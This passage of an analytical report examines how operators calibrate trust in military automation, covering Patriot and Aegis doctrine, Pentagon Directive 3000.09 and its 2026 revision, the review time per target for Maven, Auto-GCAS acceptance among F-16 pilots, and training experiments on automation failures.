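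Richard and colleagues did not assess whether a person can effectively supervise these agents. They argue that operators need a defined performance baseline to calibrate their reliance, so testers must first establish how stable the agent is. Because neither a high approval rate nor any other count of agreement proves effective oversight, they also recommend recording when and why operators reject recommendations.

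## Doctrine and concepts of operation: when the system may act and whether the operator can intervene

Crews in combat follow rules written in advance and do not consult test results, so a test finding helps them only if it changed those rules or the related training. For an autonomous system, the rules must specify where crews may use it, which mode they may put it in, and who may override it.

### Turning test results into rules

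Suppose the imaginary ship described earlier uses its classifier to identify 200 vessels on a patrol. At the highest error rates consistent with its tests, the classifier could mislabel one vessel if the whole patrol took place on the open sea in clear weather, 10 in heavy rain, and 28 near a coast. A commander who can tolerate one wrong label per patrol but not 10 would allow automatic identification only on the open sea in clear weather. If the patrol met only 20 vessels, the classifier could mislabel about one in heavy rain, so the commander could allow automatic identification in those conditions too. Testers can't write the rule alone because it also depends on the mission and on how much harm the commander will accept.

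A rule also needs a boundary that the crew can recognize, such as a distance from land that they can read off a chart, because "near a coast" is too vague. The distance should be based on those tested in the trials. If testers ran their coastal trials within 5 miles of land and their open-sea trials beyond 50, a rule allowing automatic identification from 5 miles outward would cover 45 miles of water that nobody tested.

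The rule must specify who can change the mode or stop an engagement, and what crews should do when they can't reach that person. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only by radio relay. A rule that required headquarters to approve every shot would have left the battery defenseless whenever the relay failed.

Doctrine can determine whether a weapon operates autonomously at all. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. The drone can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If only procedure imposes such a limit, a commander could lift it with an order,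 without any change to the drone that would prompt a new test. Earlier tests in which operators approved every target would provide little evidence of how well they could supervise a drone that chose its own targets.

### How the Navy and the Army used similar machines

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defense system. It found that the two systems offer nearly the same modes but that the Army and the Navy gave their crews different instructions. Both crews can identify tracks by hand or let the computer do it, and Aegis has close equivalents of Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes.

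Aegis crews control these functions with sets of rules in the ship's computer, which the Navy also calls doctrines. One sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area, another assigns identities to tracks, and a third removes false tracks, such as weather clutter, from the display. Crews can activate them separately or together, so they might let the computer send the queries while people interpret the replies. Kahn and colleagues describe Patriot's automatic identification as a single mode. The Aegis arrangement suits operators whose trust has high functional specificity, because they can rely on one function without relying on the others.

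The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, reversing its 1984 instructions to units, and noted that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. The Navy's training and doctrine favored human decisions. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to a contact that did not reply. A pilot's view of an aircraft is much better evidence than the second radar of the same design that the Patriot batteries had in 2003.

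However, the manual required crews to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. Under the threshold rule, silence justifies firing only if hostile aircraft are common enough or the harm from missing one is great enough. Near a civilian air route, hostile aircraft may be far too rare to meet the first condition.

The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier.

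Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. Their account supports a weaker conclusion, because it describes a crew that did not seem to recognize the information in front of it. Someone who misreads a display, or is too busy to look at it, has not judged the display unreliable. Evidence of Aegis's accuracy might have helped a crew that distrusted it, but a crew that failed to take in the altitude needed a clearer display, or a sailor whose only job was to call out whether the aircraft was climbing.

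The comparison can't establish which service's approach was safer, because it rests on a handful of incidents and gives no error rates. A ship can also assign more people to an engagement than a Patriot battery can fit in its van. But the Vincennes is good evidence that giving people the decision does not ensure that they use the information the machine provides. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organizations review their policies regularly and update them as technology changes. The Army's default mode shows that a change of mission should also prompt a review, since a rule suited to ballistic missiles stayed in force when Patriot had to operate among thousands of friendly aircraft.

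### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

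The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and functions of a single weapon. That judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control.

The directive is more specific about the work that has to support this judgment.

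| Area | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Realistic developmental and operational tests, including against an enemy that adapts | How reliable the weapon must be |
| Training | Certification by the services that operators have trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures | How to show that operators know when and how often it fails |
| Doctrine | Doctrine and procedures, with periodic reviews, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits | How soon a new test finding must change them |
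| Interfaces | Displays that trained operators readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear steps for turning functions on and off | How many seconds an operator needs to intervene |
| Retesting | Tests of later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, with further tests of new operating states as the Pentagon's test office directs | Whether crews must retrain before they use the changed version |

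The services must also watch for changes in the design or the operating environment that call for more testing. Commanders in the field must use each weapon consistently with its testing, training, doctrine and approval. On paper, the directive covers most of the feedback loops that failed before 2003.

The directive's weak point is the word "periodically", because a periodic review could have left Patriot's firing doctrine unchanged for years after testers found that the computer misclassified tracks. The directive makes the services responsible for training and doctrine, but like the Army process that Hawley criticized, it requires no correction plan when testers find a problem with either. A revision could fix this by setting a deadline for the services to address each serious test finding in their training and doctrine.

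Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or environment can require a new review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attack under an operator's supervision, provided they target equipment and not people. That exemption appears to cover Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles, although both have killed people by mistake. The requirements for testing, training and doctrine still apply to them.

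The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review process, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly the Pentagon applies it.

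The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, and three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey asked about the department's responsible AI principles, not the directive. But the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's plan for putting those principles into practice. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

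### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which pushes the armed forces to adopt AI faster. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that.

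The Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post's coverage. No public report of its release had appeared by early December, so what it will change remains unknown. Congress may learn of the changes before the public does, because the law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

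Policy may be moving toward less direct human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's description of future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, according to the doctrine, people initiate the actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with the doctrine because the quoted passage is about the future. Adevărul reports that at United Nations talks in September, the United States and Russia secured the removal of draft provisions that would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and a person to verify targets identified by AI.

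Meanwhile, the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If the revised directive arrives late, the command's first concepts of operation may be based on the 2023 rules and soon need rewriting.

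Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary of Defense in June that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Just Security proposed a narrower revision that would clarify the directive's definitions. In one of its examples, a commander sends a swarm of drones to destroy a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a specific group that an operator has selected, but it does not settle whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. Even a drone that recognizes tanks perfectly might be unable to distinguish the ones the commander meant. A concept of operations could deal with this by limiting each approval to a set time and area, beyond which the drones would need new approval.

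### A manual for aircraft that surprise their operators

A test pilot argued in War on the Rocks in 2026 that treating unexpected behavior as a fault, as most operating procedures do, is the wrong rule for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. An ordinary autopilot follows prewritten rules, so a departure from them is a malfunction and the operator should stop it. But an AI agent searches for solutions that its operators may not anticipate, and some of these will be good. The Air Force will have paid billions for what the pilot calls "just another drone" if operators override everything they do not understand, because they will block the good solutions too.

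The pilot wants a manual on supervising agents that applies to every aircraft with the same control software. The Air Force already has manuals for flight testing and casualty evacuation that cover many types of aircraft. The new one would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since an agent may struggle with things that people find easy. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops over a rectangular area might adapt to a strike mission more easily than to the same support mission over an irregular area. The manual would express risk as a probability instead of relying on intuition, and would account for how much attention the operator can spare.

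The pilot rejects putting this detail in Directive 3000.09 because the directive is too general, and that seems right. The directive already requires training on a system's capabilities and limits, and the manual would be one way to provide it.

However, the pilot's own flight test shows a risk in the proposal. In the control software's first live flight on one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and speed while staying inside a marked area, which required it to choose which way to turn. It made an inappropriate turn. The pilot took over and commanded a preplanned heading to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision. The unexpected turn was an error, so the old rule of stopping the machine first was correct in this case.

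A manual that tells operators to expect surprises could help people excuse such errors. After a bad turn, the manufacturer could always suggest that the agent had found something its operator missed. Patriot crews had learned a similar attitude in 2003, when they assumed that an unlikely symbol on the screen reflected information the computer had and they lacked.

The threshold rule can separate the cases. Let g be the chance that a surprising action is right, B the benefit lost by overriding a right one, and C the harm done by allowing a wrong one. Leaving the agent alone is the better choice only when g × B is greater than (1 − g) × C, which means

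g > C / (B + C).

Suppose the agent turns unexpectedly near another aircraft, and a collision would be 999 times as bad as losing the benefit of a correct turn. The operator should override the agent unless the turn is more than 99.9 percent likely to be right. If the agent instead picks an odd search pattern in empty airspace, where a bad pattern would do half as much harm as a good one would do good, the operator should leave it alone whenever the pattern is more than one-third likely to be right. A good manual would therefore classify tasks by the harm a mistake could do as well as by their difficulty for the agent. It would also set some limits in advance, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft, that no explanation could justify breaking.

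Someone still has to measure g for each task. Testers could record every action that surprised an operator and ask people who did not build the agent to judge it from what the agent had sensed, before they learn how it turned out. Operators who override an action never find out whether it would have worked, so testers would have to replay those cases in simulation. If 30 surprising turns all proved to be right, the zero-failure bound would still allow about 10 percent of such turns to be wrong. Showing that 99.9 percent are right would take about 3,000 turns with no errors. Until then, operators have good reason to treat a surprise near other aircraft as a fault, and can be more curious where a mistake would do little harm.

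### Time, information, authority and an alternative

An operator may know exactly how reliable a machine is and still be unable to prevent its mistakes. Calibrated trust can change an outcome only if the operator has time to act, information about the specific case, the authority to intervene, and a better option than the machine's proposed action.

Operators need enough time to notice the problem, check it, decide and act. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, so testers should measure whether real crews can do this. Measuring the average response time is not enough, because if crews take eight seconds on average and have 10, many of the slower crews will still be too late.

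Information means evidence on whether the machine is wrong this time, preferably from a source that does not make the same mistakes. The crew that fired on the Tornado knew that the aircraft had not answered, but lacked the codes they needed to interpret its silence. The Vincennes crew, if Kahn and colleagues are right, had the information available but did not take it in, so it could not help them intervene.

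Operators can lack the authority to fire or the authority to hold fire. After the F/A-18 was lost, Patriot crews were no longer allowed to fire in self-defense, however sure they were of a threat. One crew, by Riggs's account, rightly held fire on the second F/A-18, but to do so it had to risk disobeying an order to launch. With a rule in place, the crew could have known beforehand whether contrary data entitled it to wait.

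The alternative to relying on the system might be another sensor, a delay, a different weapon or a change of course. A captain who distrusts the Phalanx will still switch it on when a missile is seconds away, because none of these is available.

An operator needs all four at once. If each were independently present in 90 percent of engagements, all four would be present in only about 66 percent. In practice they are related, because a crew with little time usually has little information too. Concepts of operation can often supply what is missing, for example by placing a radar farther forward to give more warning, or by assigning a second person to check identities.

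Once a ballistic missile is in flight, the crew may have too little time to intervene under any arrangement, and their trust in the system then makes little difference. The important decision in that case is the commander's earlier choice of mode. A commander with well-calibrated trust would allow automatic fire when missiles are likely and the airspace is clear of friendly aircraft, and withdraw permission when those aircraft return.

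### Maven and the seconds per target

The same conditions apply to software that recommends targets for people to approve. Palantir's Maven Smart System, for example, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staffs choose targets. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that plans or advises falls under the Pentagon's definitions. The rules for reviewing Maven's output may therefore have to come almost entirely from doctrine and local procedure.

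The US air campaign against Iran in 2026, Operation Epic Fury, showed how fast Maven can work. A separate War on the Rocks article reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the number of targets US forces struck with Maven's help that day at more than 1,000. The pace then slowed. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by Breaking Defense, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

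Higher figures describe what the system might do. Project Maven says it has accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day, according to War on the Rocks. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes exercises in which 20 soldiers with Maven handled a workload that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour.

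One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. At 1,000 an hour, the same person would have 3.6 seconds for each. If each target needs only one reviewer, the time available per target grows in proportion to the number of reviewers on duty. The last column of the table shows how many reviewers would need to be on duty at any moment to spend 10 minutes on each target.

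| Pace | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, 20 reviewers | Reviewers on duty for 10 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (campaign average) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes | 3 |
| 1,000 a day (first day) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 7 |
| 5,000 a day (claimed capacity) | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 35 |
| 1,000 an hour (goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds | 167 |

With three shifts, reviewing targets at the first day's pace would take 21 people, and meeting the hourly goal would take about 500. If two people had to review each target independently, both numbers would double. A real staff would have to be larger, because targets arrive in bursts and reviewers have to eat, brief their replacements and answer questions.

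The public figures do not include the number of reviewers or the time they spent, and planners may also have checked many of the first day's targets before the war began. The figures therefore do not establish that someone approved each strike in 86 seconds. At the first day's pace, a fairly small staff could have reviewed the targets carefully, but the hourly goal would require either hundreds of reviewers or a review too short to find much.

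A commander could save time by having reviewers concentrate on the doubtful cases. If they spent 10 minutes on 100 of the 1,000 targets and 30 seconds on each of the others, the review would take about 24 hours of one person's time. But this works only if someone can tell which 100 are doubtful.

That is difficult when the underlying record is wrong. Al-Monitor (2026) cites media reports that the first day's targets included a school in a building that was once part of a military complex. NDTV describes a Pentagon investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, apparently the same school. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics have blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors, but the published accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school or what its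 reviewers saw.

If an old record still listed the building as military, a quick sorting of targets would probably have put it among the clear cases. More reviewers would have had more time, but to notice the mistake they would have needed a recent image or a report from someone who knew the area. They would also have needed the authority to remove the target, and commanders willing to strike something else or wait while they checked.

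## How trust changes with experience and training

A reviewer who has approved several hundred valid targets suggested by the same software will probably check the next one less carefully, because the reviewer has come to expect valid targets, whether or not this one is valid. Operators begin to form such expectations before they first use a system. Training is a military's best chance to correct those expectations before operators have to learn from a mistake in combat.

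### Trust before the first use

Before operators have used a system, its reputation, briefings and their superiors' attitudes shape their trust in it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which social beliefs, institutional norms and beliefs about a new technology's performance helped predict early trust in it. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues), a case study of test pilots, points to the system's reputation, pilot culture and communication within the organization as influences on trust.

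These influences differ in how much they reveal about reliability. A good briefing gives tested failure rates, while a reputation consists of stories, and people mostly retell the dramatic ones. A senior officer's order to use a system is evidence of its reliability only if the officer has seen the test results, and subordinates may not know whether the officer has. Unit policy can influence trust in the same way. In *Trust Research in AFRL*, a presentation on the Air Force Research Laboratory's work, Lyons (2021) notes that some F-16 units at first flew with a new collision avoidance system switched off. A pilot joining one of those units could easily have concluded that the system was bad.

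People also bring expectations from other machines. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew AI best. Participants' choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

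Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI rather than assigning it, so the experiment can't show that learning about AI caused these differences. The participants were also members of the public, with no lives depending on their answers. If the pattern holds for operators, though, a short introductory course could do harm by moving them from mild aversion to overreliance.

A briefing that presents a system as flawless also risks a larger loss of trust when the system makes a mistake. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites earlier research in which people who believed that automation either works perfectly or not at all lost more trust after an error.

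### A model of trust during use

A simple model shows how experience changes a first impression. Let T be the operator's trust, expressed as the chance they give the system of getting the next case right. Each success closes a fraction a of the gap between T and 1, and each failure removes a fraction b of T:

- After a success, T becomes T + a(1 − T).
- After a failure, T becomes T − bT.

When b is larger than a, a failure usually changes trust more than a success does. The table uses a = 0.1, b = 0.4 and a starting trust of 0.70, all chosen for illustration. It covers four operators over ten trials. The fourth operator switches the system off if their trust drops below 0.50.

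| Trial | No failures | Failure on trial 9 | Failure on trial 2, operator continues | Failure on trial 2, operator switches off below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.44 (off) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.44 (off) |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.44 (off) |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.44 (off) |
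| 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 (off) |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.44 (off) |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.44 (off) |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.44 (off) |

The failure on trial 9 reduces trust more than the one on trial 2, but by then the operator trusts the system enough to keep using it. The failure on trial 2 pushes trust below 0.50. Two more successes would bring it back above that level, but an operator who has switched the system off never sees them. One early failure can therefore cause lasting disuse of a system that would have been right nine times in ten.

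Operators who never switch off may still end up with too little trust. If the system's reliability is r, average trust settles over a long run at

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

When a and b are equal, this equals r, and trust is calibrated on average. With the values in the table, trust settles at about 0.69 for a system that is right 90 percent of the time and at about 0.96 for one that is right 99 percent of the time. The gap between trust and reliability is largest for mediocre systems, whose operators most need a tested reliability figure to weigh against the failures they remember.

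Some experimental evidence supports giving failures more weight. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its successes. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, fits the model less well. The automation's initial reliability affected people's trust, but trust did not follow later changes, and it fell in both groups. Performance did rise and fall with reliability. First impressions may therefore last longer than the model predicts, even when people receive immediate feedback on their results.

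The model also gives a system a single level of trust, although one operator may supervise several machines. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, asked 161 students to supervise four simulated drones that labeled vehicles as enemy or friendly. Students could accept a label or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some of them, one drone was right only 70 percent of the time while the other three were always right. Those told nothing about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally, so the bad drone lowered their trust in the good ones. Those who knew each drone's accuracy beforehand and got feedback after every response trusted the bad one less. Their trust was better calibrated, but they performed only slightly better.

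Fighter pilots seem to have been better at judging each drone separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes research in which one unreliable drone did not lower pilots' trust in the others. Giving the drones different names and apparent capabilities had no clear effect. Pilots may be used to judging the members of a formation individually. The researchers say the result needs replication. Until then, trainers shouldn't assume that students' behavior in a laboratory predicts how an experienced crew will behave.

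### Why rare failures are hard to catch

The model predicts trust of about 0.99 after 30 successes in a row. But by the zero-failure bound, those successes support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. An operator who learns from experience alone can therefore become almost certain of a system long before the evidence justifies it.

Operators' attention falls as well, because checking takes time and an operator who has checked 500 correct outputs has found no errors by doing so. Suppose one machine makes one error in every 100 cases and its operator checks 90 percent of its outputs, while another makes one error in every 1,000 and its operator checks 10 percent. If a check always reveals an error, then in 10,000 cases about 10 errors get past the first operator and 9 past the second, so the team with the machine that is ten times as reliable performs only slightly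 better.

The research review *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes inattention as central to both automation bias and complacency (monitoring a machine so poorly that the joint performance of operator and machine suffers). Both tend to increase when people are busy, which is when a military operator has most reason to hand work to the machine.

Drivers' habits can change within weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial with 29 drivers whose cars could keep their lane and adjust their speed. In the last two weeks, drivers using this feature were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel than when they drove manually. The trial suggests that inattention can develop quickly, but the pattern differed among the three groups, so it is weaker evidence of how much inattention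 to expect.

Distrust can also lead to deaths. In the slides *Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), military researchers used the crash of an Army UH-60M Black Hawk, which killed seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen, to examine why crews are reluctant to use automation. They also described a system that fighter pilots fiercely resisted but later came to trust.

### F-16 pilots and automatic ground collision avoidance

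Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out from the force of a tight turn. The Air Force calls this controlled flight into terrain, and AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities to it. Engineers first put six different manual warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots who had passed out could not respond, and others often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they seemed to come far too early.

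When a crash is imminent, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control. Pilots can turn it off, so it helps only if they leave it on. Its designers ranked avoiding a collision third among their goals, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission.

To keep the automatic pull-up system from interfering, the development team had to find out when pilots would accept a takeover. Test pilots flew toward terrain in varied conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, then rated their anxiety to show whether they had acted sooner or later than intended. From these flights, the team found the moment after which an automatic pull-up would no longer annoy a pilot. The system has to act between that moment and the last instant at which the hardest possible pull-up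 would clear the ground, an interval Lyons and colleagues call the nuisance budget.

Earlier systems triggered warnings based on height above the ground. A warning at 1,000 feet gives a pilot 10 seconds when the aircraft is descending at 100 feet per second, but only 2 seconds at 500 feet per second. That warning is too early in the first case and may be too late in the second. Basing warnings on the time left before impact removes much of this problem.

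Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its demonstrated reliability and a pull-up like the one they had learned to fly. They could anticipate a takeover because two arrowheads on their display, called chevrons, move together as the aircraft nears that point. But the test pilots had seen the system work repeatedly in planned tests, an advantage that ordinary squadrons lacked.

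The Air Force Research Laboratory followed operational pilots from 2015 to 2018. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) describe first-year interviews about how pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS had developed, how well they understood it, and what stories they had heard about it. Lyons summarized all three years in 2021.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
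|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Unwanted activations | Early errors caused uncertainty | Growing concern about a new kind of nuisance | Cause understood, fix on the way |
| Knowledge and training | Little knowledge, much confusion | Pilots practiced the recovery by triggering it themselves | System included in the pilot curriculum |

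The first-year pilots had many reasons to hesitate, and in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Lyons says that pilots initially "did not really like" a technology that took full control of their aircraft. But an early save had already helped. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the system received credit for saving its first F-16 from a crash in Syria.

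The turning point came in the second year, with a video of another save. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 and survived because of the system. By the third year, according to Lyons, the video was "kind of legendary" among pilots. The model gives every success the same weight, but this one raised trust far more than thousands of uneventful flights. Vivid evidence can correct undertrust quickly, and a video of a crash would presumably have had the opposite effect.

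Practice probably mattered too. A cockpit control lets pilots trigger the recovery themselves, and in the second year instructors told them to use it in training. Pilots could then experience the maneuver safely instead of waiting for a near-crash. They could also learn what a correct activation felt like, which would help them recognize a wrong one.

Pilots' trust kept rising even while they complained about nuisance activations. By the third year they understood the cause, could predict the activations, and knew that engineers were working on a fix. The researchers had passed pilots' comments to engineers and had given activation data to others responsible for the system, who previously knew little about activations outside testing.

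The study can't separate the effects of the saves, the training and the pilots' growing experience, because they came together and there was no comparison group. The samples also shrank by almost half, so changes in who took part might explain some of the rise. Even high trust may not match the system's reliability. Saves count only the system's successes, so to check the match, researchers would also need the number of unwanted activations per flight hour and the number of crashes the system failed to prevent while it was on.

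Too much trust could be dangerous here. Lyons and colleagues warned in their earlier study that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed the system would always save them, and might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. By the third year of the field study, pilots were using the chevrons in strafing, diving to fire at targets on the ground. The published results do not show whether this makes strafing safer, by showing pilots when to pull out, or encourages them to leave less margin.

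AFRL credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Four saves had been confirmed by 2017, so most came after the period when pilots trusted the system least. The Air Force extended the technology to the F-35 in 2019.

### Experiments that exposed trainees to failures

The F-16 pilots mostly learned from successes. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (*Misuse of automated decision aids*, 2008) tested whether people would monitor an aid better if they experienced some of its failures in training. They gave 24 people a simulated process control task and an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. They measured complacency directly by recording how much of the relevant information people looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

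People who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, but many participants still did not check enough to verify the aid's advice. Those who followed a false recommendation tended to be the ones who had checked least, although not everyone who checked little made that mistake. Because the experiment had so few participants and false recommendations, it is weak evidence of how many wrong decisions this training would prevent.

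A later experiment suggests that the benefit depends on which failures trainees experience. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar task. One group used automation that never failed, another encountered wrong diagnoses, and a third encountered faults that the automation did not detect. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test.

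People trained on faults that the aid failed to detect still showed very high automation bias when it misdiagnosed a fault. Perhaps they had learned to look for faults when the aid reported none, but assumed that it was right whenever it did report one. Practice on missiles that the computer fails to detect may therefore prepare an air defense crew poorly for a friendly aircraft that it labels a missile. The differences in trust that the groups developed in training disappeared during the test.

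Instructors can also follow trust as it changes during an exercise. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tried this with 28 people who used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Every three minutes, the software's suggested flight paths switched between good and poor without notice. Poor paths might send a drone into smoke or outside the search area. Participants could update a trust rating at any time.

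People who reported high trust in the software also behaved as if they trusted it, which supports using their ratings to measure trust. People performed significantly worse when they operated more drones. Those who had used drones before did not perform significantly better, though only five had been drone pilots or sensor operators. An instructor could use the same study design to measure how many minutes a trainee takes to notice that an aid has become worse, and how long the trainee stays suspicious after it recovers.

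### The robotic combat vehicle trial

Training doesn't always persuade soldiers to use a machine's autonomous functions, and sometimes they may be right not to. In 2020 the Army tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, with soldiers commanding them from inside modified armored vehicles. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied 12 soldiers from one platoon, who had trained in simulation and then on the vehicles.

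Four two-person crews operated the robots in live-fire gunnery and earned a qualifying score of at least 70 points in 23 of 28 engagements. Three crews scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points. The least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to identify and engage targets.

Despite these good scores, the soldiers did not trust the robots highly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who drove the robots rated their trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. Despite substantial training, soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand. A researcher who looked only at the gunnery scores could have concluded that the crews worked well with the autonomy, when they had partly avoided using it.

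Calling this undertrust would be equally wrong without knowing how reliable the autonomy was. The vehicles were early in development and had technical problems, and safety limits restricted their speed in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues expect better equipment, training and practice to raise trust. However, if the equipment had not improved, training that raised trust would have made calibration worse.

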